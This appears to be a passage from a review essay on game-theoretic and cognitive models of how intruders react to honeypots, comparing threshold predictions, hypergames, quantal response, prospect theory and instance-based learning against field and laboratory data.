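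The largest set of recent sessions confirms that such checks happen. Munteanu, Suriyanarayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Attacks Come to Those Who Wait*, analysed 546 million SSH sessions recorded on 221 honeypots in 55 countries between December 2021 and August 2024. They found that attackers had become more exploratory since 2023 and that some were actively searching for honeypots. Others used the honeypots for their own purposes, in one case as relays for attacks on other machines. Attackers who know about honeypots thus respond in at least two ways, and only the first, searching for them, resembles withdrawing.

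It is harder to establish what intruders do after a check. One approach is to examine the last event before they left. The follow-up to Rowe's experiment, *Thwarting Cyber-Attack Reconnaissance* (2007), includes a preliminary analysis of this kind, meant to show which clues turn attackers away. SANS Internet Storm Center's *DShield (Cowrie) Honeypot Stats and When Sessions Disconnect* (2026) takes this approach with 1.2 million sessions recorded on six honeypots between April 2022 and March 2026.

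In 69% of those sessions, or about 814,000, the last command was the same routine query about the machine. Two-thirds of all the sessions, or about 810,000, contained exactly 20 or exactly 22 commands. If these are largely the same sessions, the query is probably the last line of one or two widely used scripts. The intruders may instead have recognised the trap and left, since a honeypot answered the query differently from an ordinary Linux computer.

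Even then, the data fit two explanations. The script may always stop there, or it may stop because every honeypot of this type gives the same wrong answer. Correcting the answer on half of the honeypots would show which explanation is right, because a script that reacts to the wrong answer would continue only on the corrected ones. The SANS Internet Storm Center lists more realistic replies as a possible next step.

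The same difficulty affects *HoneyGPT* (2024), which describes a honeypot that uses a language model to write its replies. In a field comparison, intruders often left Cowrie after it gave rigid answers to their questions about the system, while the language model kept them engaged. The researchers conclude that the intruders had recognised Cowrie as a honeypot. But Cowrie also fails to carry out many complicated commands, so the intruders may have left simply because the machine did not work.

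AI agents can state their suspicions, as those in the Honeyval tests did, so their sessions might one day be more informative. But such agents were still very rare among real intruders when *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) reported on three months of monitoring. Only a handful of more than eight million interactions looked like the work of a language model, and one of the two published examples was probably a human typing slowly.

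### Intruders who leave no session

All these records have a selection problem. Suppose that 1,000 intruders with a threshold prior of 0.41 come across a honeypot, and that 600 of them believe h is 0.2 while 400 believe it is 0.6. In the basic game, the first group attacks and the second stays away, so the honeypot records 600 sessions, all of them attacks. If the defender adds an obvious clue that raises h above the threshold for half of the first group, the honeypot records 300 sessions, again all attacks. The share of intruders who attack falls from 60% to 30%, but the share of recorded sessions that are attacks stays at 100%.

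Suspicion affects the number of sessions, but to interpret that number a researcher has to know how many intruders looked at the machine and decided against attacking it. Honeypots record some of these visits. Munteanu's honeypots recorded 45 million connections in which nobody tried a password and 258 million in which every login attempt failed. But programs that are only mapping the internet also connect and leave, as do programs that have run out of passwords, so these totals don't show how many intruders suspected a trap.

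Barron and Nikiforakis acknowledge that some intruders may have recognised Cowrie and logged out, but argue that this would affect all their honeypots equally and leave the comparisons valid. That argument is reasonable for differences in location but less safe for differences in files, because a suspicious intruder may stay if the files look realistic.

Researchers can reduce selection bias by varying something that intruders see only after they get in, since the same kinds of people then reach every version. *Demystifying Deception Technology* (Fraunholz, Duque Anton and colleagues, 2018) cites field studies that varied the welcome message and the machine's resources in this way. This design can show whether a clue makes intruders leave sooner, but it still excludes everyone who was suspicious enough not to enter.

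Intruders who log in and then do nothing might seem to be the ones who became suspicious at the last moment. Their share varies enormously:

| Source | Sessions after login | Share with no commands |
|---|---|---|
| Munteanu and colleagues | 243 million | 33% |
| Schneider and colleagues, control | 149 | 34% (at most one command) |
| Barron and Nikiforakis, leaked passwords | 93 | 19% (no activity at all) |
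| SANS Internet Storm Center | 1.2 million | 1% |

Some of this variation arises because the studies count sessions differently. Many of the silent logins can also be explained without assuming that the intruder suspected a honeypot. Programs that guess passwords often report a success and disconnect. Others use the machine to relay their own traffic, which requires no typed commands. In the first round of Barron and Nikiforakis's study, two-thirds of logins were used this way, and the intruders kept sending requests even though the honeypots never delivered any.

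The games can still be relevant when attacks are automated. Rowe and colleagues point out that people write and test these programs, so a person's judgement about honeypots can affect every later run. But if a program repeats one decision 200,000 times, a count of sessions treats it as evidence of 200,000 decisions.

None of the studies measured what intruders believed, which is hard to infer from outside. Morishita's search found about 5,000 honeypots among 8.4 million machines that accepted connections over Telnet, a predecessor of SSH. That puts h at 0.06%. At that prior, a rational attacker in the basic game attacks every machine unless L is at least roughly 1,700 times G. Even if the search missed nine honeypots out of ten, L would have to be about 170 times G to deter the attacker.

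But intruders decide what to do after a password has worked, and a successful login makes it more likely that the machine is a honeypot. Munteanu's honeypots accept any password except one. If every honeypot accepts the password an intruder tries, and only 1% of ordinary machines do, then a machine that lets the intruder in has a 6% probability of being a honeypot. If only 0.1% of ordinary machines accept it, the probability is 38%, close to the threshold of 41% in Pawlick and Zhu's example. Continuing after a login could therefore be clearly the better choice or only slightly better, depending on which figure the intruder assumed, and the recorded session would look the same.

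## Why do the predictions fail, and can the models be repaired?

The basic game predicts that attacks stop at a threshold. Participants in laboratory games kept attacking above it, and professionals who had heard that a network might be deceptive slowed down instead of leaving. Recorded sessions fit almost any belief an intruder might have held. The repair depends on the explanation. The researcher may have had the attackers' payoffs wrong, the attackers may have held different beliefs from those assumed in the model, or they may not have chosen the action with the highest payoff.

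### What the attacker has to lose

The threshold prior, G/(G + L), depends heavily on L. With G at 15 units, it takes these values:

| Loss from attacking a honeypot (L) | Threshold prior | Honeypots needed to protect 100 production systems |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.41 | 69 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 301 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 1,501 |

A program that tries common passwords on every address it finds takes almost no effort to run per attempt, and its owner loses little if a honeypot records it. When L is 1, attacking is still the better choice even if nine in ten machines are honeypots. The basic game therefore predicts that such programs will attack almost any machine, so their failure to avoid honeypots is not evidence against the game.

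The same intruder can also have a different L for each tool. An intruder who uses a secret attack method on a honeypot may lose the method. If that loss is worth 150 units, the threshold is 0.09, so the intruder might run a password-guessing program against a machine but hold back the secret method. A researcher who counts attacks without separating them by tool would be averaging over two thresholds.

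In a laboratory the experimenter sets G and L in points, but participants may not care about points. In the experiment by Katakwar and colleagues that varied the share of honeypots, losing a point cost participants no money, so L may have been close to zero for them. If so, it was reasonable for them to attack networks full of honeypots. Repeating the experiment with real money at stake for every point would show how much of the gap comes from indifference to points.

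### What one attack reveals

If attackers choose what pays best, an attack shows only that the attacker expected to gain from it, or that

(1 − h) × G > h × L.

Even if the researcher knows that G is 15, this is one inequality with two unknowns:

| If the attacker's h is | An attack shows that L is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 135 |
| 0.5 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 |

A researcher who assumes that L is 22 will conclude from an attack that the attacker's estimate of h was below 0.41, while one who assumes that L is 1 can conclude only that it was below 0.94. The recorded session does not show which assumption is right.

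A bad prediction therefore need not refute the theory, because a different L may fit the data. A model in which attackers have nothing to lose predicts that they all attack, and this can prove correct even if the attackers never thought about honeypots, so a good prediction need not confirm the theory either. L probably also varies between intruders. Schneider and colleagues saw some ignore a honeypot's insults and others send insults back, which suggests that they wanted different things from the machine.

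An experimenter can separate the effect of belief from the effect of loss by varying the prize. An attack is worthwhile if the prize G is greater than L × h/(1 − h), where L is the loss from attacking a honeypot and h is the probability that a machine is a honeypot. Suppose the experimenter tells one group of participants that 20% of the machines are honeypots and another that 50% are. The smallest prize worth attacking for is L/4 in the first group and L in the second. The second group should therefore require a prize four times as large, whatever the value of L, as long as it is the same in both groups. If the second group requires only twice as much, the participants probably did not accept the announced odds as stated.

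The experimenter can also ask participants what they believe. Friedman (2019) recorded beliefs and actions separately in experimental games and found noise in both. Players in different roles also misjudged their opponents in different ways, even though they had all seen and played the same games. In a honeypot experiment with G at 15 and L at 22, a participant who puts h at 0.2 and attacks has followed the model, but one who puts h at 0.6 and attacks either cares less about the loss than the experimenter intended or has chosen badly.

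### Attackers who are playing a different game

Some attackers may not consider honeypots at all. The basic game cannot represent these attackers properly because it assumes that both sides know the rules and agree on h.

A hypergame drops that assumption. It consists of the actual game, the game the attacker thinks they are playing, and the game the defender thinks they are playing. If the attacker's version contains no honeypots, every attack seems worth 15 units, so the attacker attacks at any true h and any L. Disguising a production system as a honeypot does not protect it from such an attacker, who does not recognise what it is imitating.

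In *Foureye* (2022), Wan, Cho and colleagues built a much larger hypergame. An intruder moves through a simulated network of 500 machines in six stages, from looking around to stealing data. Each side has eight strategies. Four of the defender's are deceptive, and one of these is to switch on a set of 75 honeypots. When the defender knows which stage the intruder has reached, it chooses among the defences that suit that stage. Often it is unsure, and then it chooses among all eight. The two sides can therefore be choosing from different lists of moves, and so playing different games.

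Each player also has a level of uncertainty between 0 and 1. The attacker's is

1 − exp(−λ(1 + (1 − a)d)/T),

where T is how long the attacker has watched the network, a is the chance of seeing through a deception, d is 1 if the defender is using deception and 0 if not, and λ is a constant. With λ at 1 and a at 0.25, deception raises the attacker's uncertainty from 0.63 to 0.83 after one period. After ten periods it raises it only from 0.10 to 0.16.

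In the simulations, the network survived longest when the defender used deception and neither side had perfect information. The defender's expected payoff was lowest in the same case, partly because deception takes a lot of resources. A defender who used this model to maximise that payoff would therefore not be maximising how long the network survives.

Foureye's attacker knows that defenders may use deception and sometimes detects it. Wan and colleagues also did not compare the model with the behaviour of real attackers. Its formula for the attacker's uncertainty is an assumption, and a team with several of the same members assumed a different formula. In Anwar, Zhu and colleagues' *Honeypot-Based Cyber Deception Against Malicious Reconnaissance via Hypergame Theory*, the attacker's uncertainty depends only on how easily they can detect the two kinds of honeypot. With the default detection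 chances of 50% for low-interaction honeypots and 20% for high-interaction ones, it stays at 0.70 however long the game lasts. Data on how attackers' uncertainty changes over time could show which formula is more accurate, but neither team had any.

An experimenter can test for unawareness by mentioning honeypots to some attackers and not to others, since the mention should most affect people who had not thought of them. Warning professional testers about deception changed how they treated decoys, so a wrong prior could plausibly explain some attacks on real networks. It cannot explain much of what happened in the laboratory, because Gutierrez and colleagues told every participant what a honeypot was, and many players in the insider attack game could see h on the screen.

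### Mistakes that depend on what they cost

In the basic game, an attacker who expects to lose a hundredth of a unit withdraws as reliably as one who expects to lose ten. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) describes an alternative, quantal response models, in which people usually choose the better action but make more mistakes when the payoffs are nearly equal. The idea goes back to psychologists who asked people to compare two lights or two sounds and found that their answers were less reliable when the difference was small.

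The most common version uses the logit formula. If x is the expected payoff from attacking minus the payoff from withdrawing, the probability of attacking is

1 / (1 + e^(−λx)).

Here λ is the attacker's sensitivity to payoffs (not the λ in Foureye). When λ is zero, the attacker is equally likely to choose either action. As λ grows, the attacker comes closer to always choosing the better one.

With G at 15 and L at 22, x is 15 − 37h, which is 3.9 when h = 0.3. With λ at 0.2, the exponent is −0.78. Since e^(−0.78) is about 0.46, the attack rate is 1/1.46, or about 69%.

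| Share of honeypots | Value of attacking | Attack rate, λ = 0.2 | Attack rate, λ = 2 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.3 | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 3.9 | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 40.5% (threshold) | 0 | 50% | 50% | any rate |
| 50% | −3.5 | 33% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 70% | −10.9 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The sudden drop becomes a slope. There is already a visible decline between 10% and 30%, where the equilibrium predicts none.

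In a quantal response equilibrium, both players make such mistakes and both allow for the other's. In the basic honeypot game, the defender then gives each type of machine either appearance half the time, and the attacker ignores appearances. If the attacker favoured one appearance, the defender would give it to honeypots more often, as in the original game. The repaired model therefore still predicts that attackers ignore free disguises. It also determines what attackers should believe about a machine that looks unlike all the others, because mistakes ensure that every appearance sometimes occurs, so Bayes' rule always applies.

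An experimenter can test this explanation against the others by changing the stakes. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the threshold at 0.41 but makes x ten times as large, so the λ = 0.2 column becomes the λ = 2 column. The experimenter can also check whether each person makes the same choice every time they face the same odds, as they would if people differed only in G or L and did not make random mistakes.

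Results from other games suggest that higher stakes would help only partly. Goeree and colleagues describe the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take a growing sum of money or pass it on. In equilibrium, the first player takes it immediately, but in experiments fewer than 10% do. People take the money sooner when thousands of dollars are involved, but still much less often than predicted.

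### A formula that can fit too much

In the insider attack game, attacking after a warning is worth exactly zero on average, so the logit formula predicts an attack rate of 50% whatever λ is. The equilibrium predicts no attacks, but people attacked almost three quarters of the time. The formula therefore explains about two thirds of the gap between the equilibrium and what people did. This fits a remark by Camerer, Ho and Chong that quantal response equilibrium "almost always explains the direction of deviations" from standard equilibrium.

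The formula seems to do better in the experiment that varied the share of honeypots, at least if each of the 20 servers counts as a separate option alongside declining to attack. With λ at 0.33, it gives attack rates of 99%, 95% and 79% for honeypot shares of 25%, 50% and 75%. The observed rates were 98%, 89% and 79%, a good fit for a model with one adjustable number.

The same formula does not fit the earlier experiment with networks of two, six and twelve servers. Half the servers were honeypots and gains equalled losses, so attacking was again worth zero on average and λ had no effect. The formula predicts attack rates of 67%, 86% and 92%, but the actual rates were 48%, 94% and 97%. The first fit also depends on how one counts the options. If the only options are to attack or not, the formula cannot give an attack rate above 50% when three quarters of the servers are honeypots.

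Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that if players' errors can take any form with an average of zero, a researcher who has seen the data can always choose errors that match the behaviour in any single game. Suppose that h is 0.5, so that an attack loses 3.5 units on average, and that attackers overestimate its value by 5 units 80% of the time and underestimate it by 20 units the rest of the time. These errors average zero, but an attack appears to gain 1.5 units in 80% of cases, so the attack rate is 80%.

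Goeree and colleagues reply that nearly everyone who applies the theory assumes that errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every action. The attack rate then has to be 50% when the two actions have equal payoffs and cannot exceed 50% when attacking has the lower payoff. Using one λ for several versions of a game restricts the model further. Haile and colleagues agree that such assumptions make the theory testable, but note that the theory may still rule out little in some simple games with two actions. They also describe how researchers changed the restricted model when it failed, in one case by giving each player a separate λ and in another by adding a parameter for the player's dislike of risk.

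An error can represent either an attacker's mistake in working out what an attack is worth or a real benefit that the researcher left out, such as the fun of breaking in. The formula is the same for both, so it does not separate imperfect choice from wrong payoffs. The difference may matter to a defender, because attackers may make fewer mistakes with practice, but practice gives them no reason to stop doing something they enjoy.

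### Losses that count double

According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, and give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. *Prospect Theoretic Study of Honeypot Defense Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Tian, Ji and colleagues, 2020) applies the theory to honeypots that protect a power grid from well-resourced intruders who stay hidden for a long time.

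If a loss counts for twice as much as an equal gain, L is effectively 44 instead of 22, and the threshold falls from 0.41 to 0.25. The defender would then need only 35 honeypots per 100 production systems. Loss aversion alone should therefore make attackers more cautious than the equilibrium predicts, but participants in the laboratory were less cautious. When gains and losses are equal, loss aversion would lower the threshold from 50% to 33%, so the model would also fail to predict the high attack rate in the group facing 50% honeypots.

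Probability weighting has the opposite effect when honeypots are common, because a 75% chance of a honeypot feels smaller than it is. For an attack to be attractive when gains equal losses, that chance would have to feel smaller than 50%, or 33% if losses count double, and such a large distortion seems unlikely. Giving players of the insider attack game some points to lose made little lasting difference, which also counts against loss aversion as a major influence there.

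Professionals with a reputation or a criminal record to worry about could behave differently. Loss aversion also affects how someone attacks. In *PsybORG+* (2024), simulated intruders with strong loss aversion prefer a stealthier, less risky search for services to an aggressive one. Others, with strong confirmation bias, keep believing that a server exists after many failed logins because they once found a file with a password for it. Since the researchers wrote these biases into the program, the simulation can help test methods for detecting them but cannot show how common they are.

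### Memory instead of odds

Instance-based learning is a theory from cognitive psychology that does without h, at least as a number the attacker calculates. The attacker remembers what happened in similar situations and acts on that. A model of this kind works as follows:

1. Each decision leaves a memory, or instance, of the situation, what the attacker did and what came of it.
2. When a new decision comes up, each memory gets a strength. Recent, frequent and similar experiences are stronger, and a random element makes recall imperfect.
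3. The model averages the remembered outcomes, weighted by strength, to get the expected value of attacking.
4. It attacks if that value beats the alternative, and then stores the new outcome.

Suppose a machine pays 15 points when it is real and loses 5 when it is a honeypot. The attacker gained from it 16, 9 and 4 rounds ago and lost in the last round. A common assumption is that a memory's strength falls with the square root of its age, which gives the gains weights of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 and the loss a weight of 1. Ignoring similarity and randomness, the expected value is

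(1.08 × 15 − 1 × 5) / 2.08 = 5.4.

The plain average of the four outcomes is 10, so one recent loss has almost halved the machine's apparent value. If the attacker tries something else for a round, the loss begins to fade and the value recovers to 6.7. This could explain why people abandon a good machine after one bad result and later come back to it.

By contrast, the players in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* weight every past round equally, which helps their behaviour settle at the equilibrium. *Co-ADAM* (2026) keeps the signalling game but makes the attacker discount deceptive signals more each time it experiences them.

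In *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues used an instance-based model to explain why players of the insider attack game ignored so many warnings. Their model stores what the attacker expected as well as what happened. If the attacker expects to gain 5 points but loses 5, the two memories cancel out when they are equally strong, so the attacker learns less from the loss than they should. The researchers regard this as a source of confirmation bias. An attack that succeeds after a warning also weakens the attacker's belief in later warnings.

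The researchers ran the model 1,000 times and compared the results with the choices of 100 players. The model's attack rates were typically within about 4 percentage points of the players', and it reproduced the spread between individuals, including the large group who attacked almost every time. The logit formula, with the same λ for every player, predicts no such group after warnings that make attacking worth zero.

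### Five models of the same players

Gutierrez and colleagues used their participants' choices to compare an instance-based model with four simpler ones. A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats a choice that gained points and picks another machine at random after a loss. An ε-greedy player picks at random 20% of the time and otherwise attacks the machine with the best average so far. In a second version, the share of random picks falls steadily to zero. Thompson sampling counts each machine's successes and failures. In every round it uses those counts to draw a plausible success rate for each machine, calculates what an attack would be worth at that rate, and attacks the machine with the highest value. The draws vary widely when it has little experience, so it explores more at first and less as its experience grows.

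The researchers measured how often players switched machines overall, after a honeypot and after a success, and how often they chose the best machine. The table shows each model's average error over these four measures. An error of 0.12 means the model was typically off by about 12 percentage points.

| Model | Honeypots always on the same machines | Fixed random mixture | Defender that learns |
|---|---|---|---|
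| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| ε-greedy | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| ε-greedy, decreasing | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Instance-based learning | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Thompson sampling came closest to how often people switched when they faced the fixed random mixture, and the instance-based model came closest when the honeypots never moved. Against the learning defender the two models were equally close, but people averaged 173 points, the instance-based model 199 and Thompson sampling 332. A model can therefore match how often people switch and still score almost twice as high as they do, which matters to a defender who wants to know how much an attacker will gain.

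The instance-based model had an advantage in this comparison because Gutierrez and colleagues fitted three of its parameters separately to the data for each defender, while Thompson sampling, as they describe it, has no such parameters. The fitted rate at which memories fade was 0.1 against the learning defender, 0.5 against the random mixture and 1.2 when the honeypots never moved. A memory from 16 rounds ago keeps about three quarters of the strength of one from the last round at a rate of 0.1, but less than 4% at 1.2. People's memories presumably do not change that much with the opponent, so the fitted rate is probably compensating for something missing from the model.

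### Preparing for the most capable attacker

Supporters of equilibrium models can reply that the models are meant to help a defender who has to prepare for the most capable attacker, not the average one. Such an attacker may study the defence for months and exploit any weakness in it. Cranford and colleagues point out that mathematicians have proved the value of the bluffing scheme in the insider attack game against a perfectly rational attacker, and it also gave some protection against ordinary players. Tuning a defence to ordinary players has risks too. Durkota and colleagues found that the placement that did best against their average respondent did badly against a worst-case attacker.

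This is a good argument when one side's loss is the other's gain, as in the honeypot selection game. A defender who plays the equilibrium strategy is then guaranteed a certain average payoff, and an attacker's mistakes can only raise it. The basic game is different because an attacker who unwisely attacks a production system still does damage. The table compares the defender's average payoff per machine against a rational attacker and against one who follows the logit formula with λ at 0.2.

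| Share of honeypots | Rational attacker | Attacker who makes mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 0.59 | −1.59 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 73% | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.29 |

In equilibrium, the defender stops adding honeypots just above a 41% share, where the less rational attacker still attacks half the machines. Against that attacker, the defender does best with about 73% honeypots, or 270 per 100 production systems instead of 69. Choosing 73% loses the defender about 0.3 units per machine if the attacker is rational and gains 1.9 if not. The exact share depends on λ, whose value here is only illustrative, but a defender who is unsure how rational its attackers are should install more honeypots than the equilibrium number.

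### Fitting old data and predicting new data

A model with more adjustable parameters will usually fit old data better, so the fairest test is to fix the parameters first and then predict behaviour in a new situation. With Gutierrez and colleagues' results, a researcher could already fit the instance-based model to the players who faced one defender and see how well it predicts the players who faced the other two.

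*Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity* describes another approach, in which the model must make useful forecasts during play. Online participants attack a computer-controlled defender, which either follows a fixed or randomised strategy from game theory or uses a cognitive model that tracks the participant's choices. One version of the cognitive model also adjusts its parameters to that person during the game. Each defender faces 40 participants, who earn five cents per win. Comparing the number of wins tests whether predicting the individual works better for the defender than the game-theoretic strategy.

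Cranford and colleagues ran the most direct test in the insider attack game. In their instance-based model, players stop believing warnings after getting away with ignoring a few, so the researchers designed a scheme to restore that belief. Before each block of trials, the scheme estimates from a player's history how likely they are to attack after a warning, giving recent choices more weight by the same square-root rule for memory. For example, the estimate is about 82% for someone who attacked after warnings one and four trials ago and withdrew after one nine trials ago. When the expected benefit is large enough, the defender stops bluffing for a block, so every attack after a warning loses points.

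The model predicted that more players would heed the warnings than under the original scheme, and a new experiment confirmed this. But players attacked more often than the model predicted. The model had been accurate for the original scheme but was less accurate for a defence that players had not met before.
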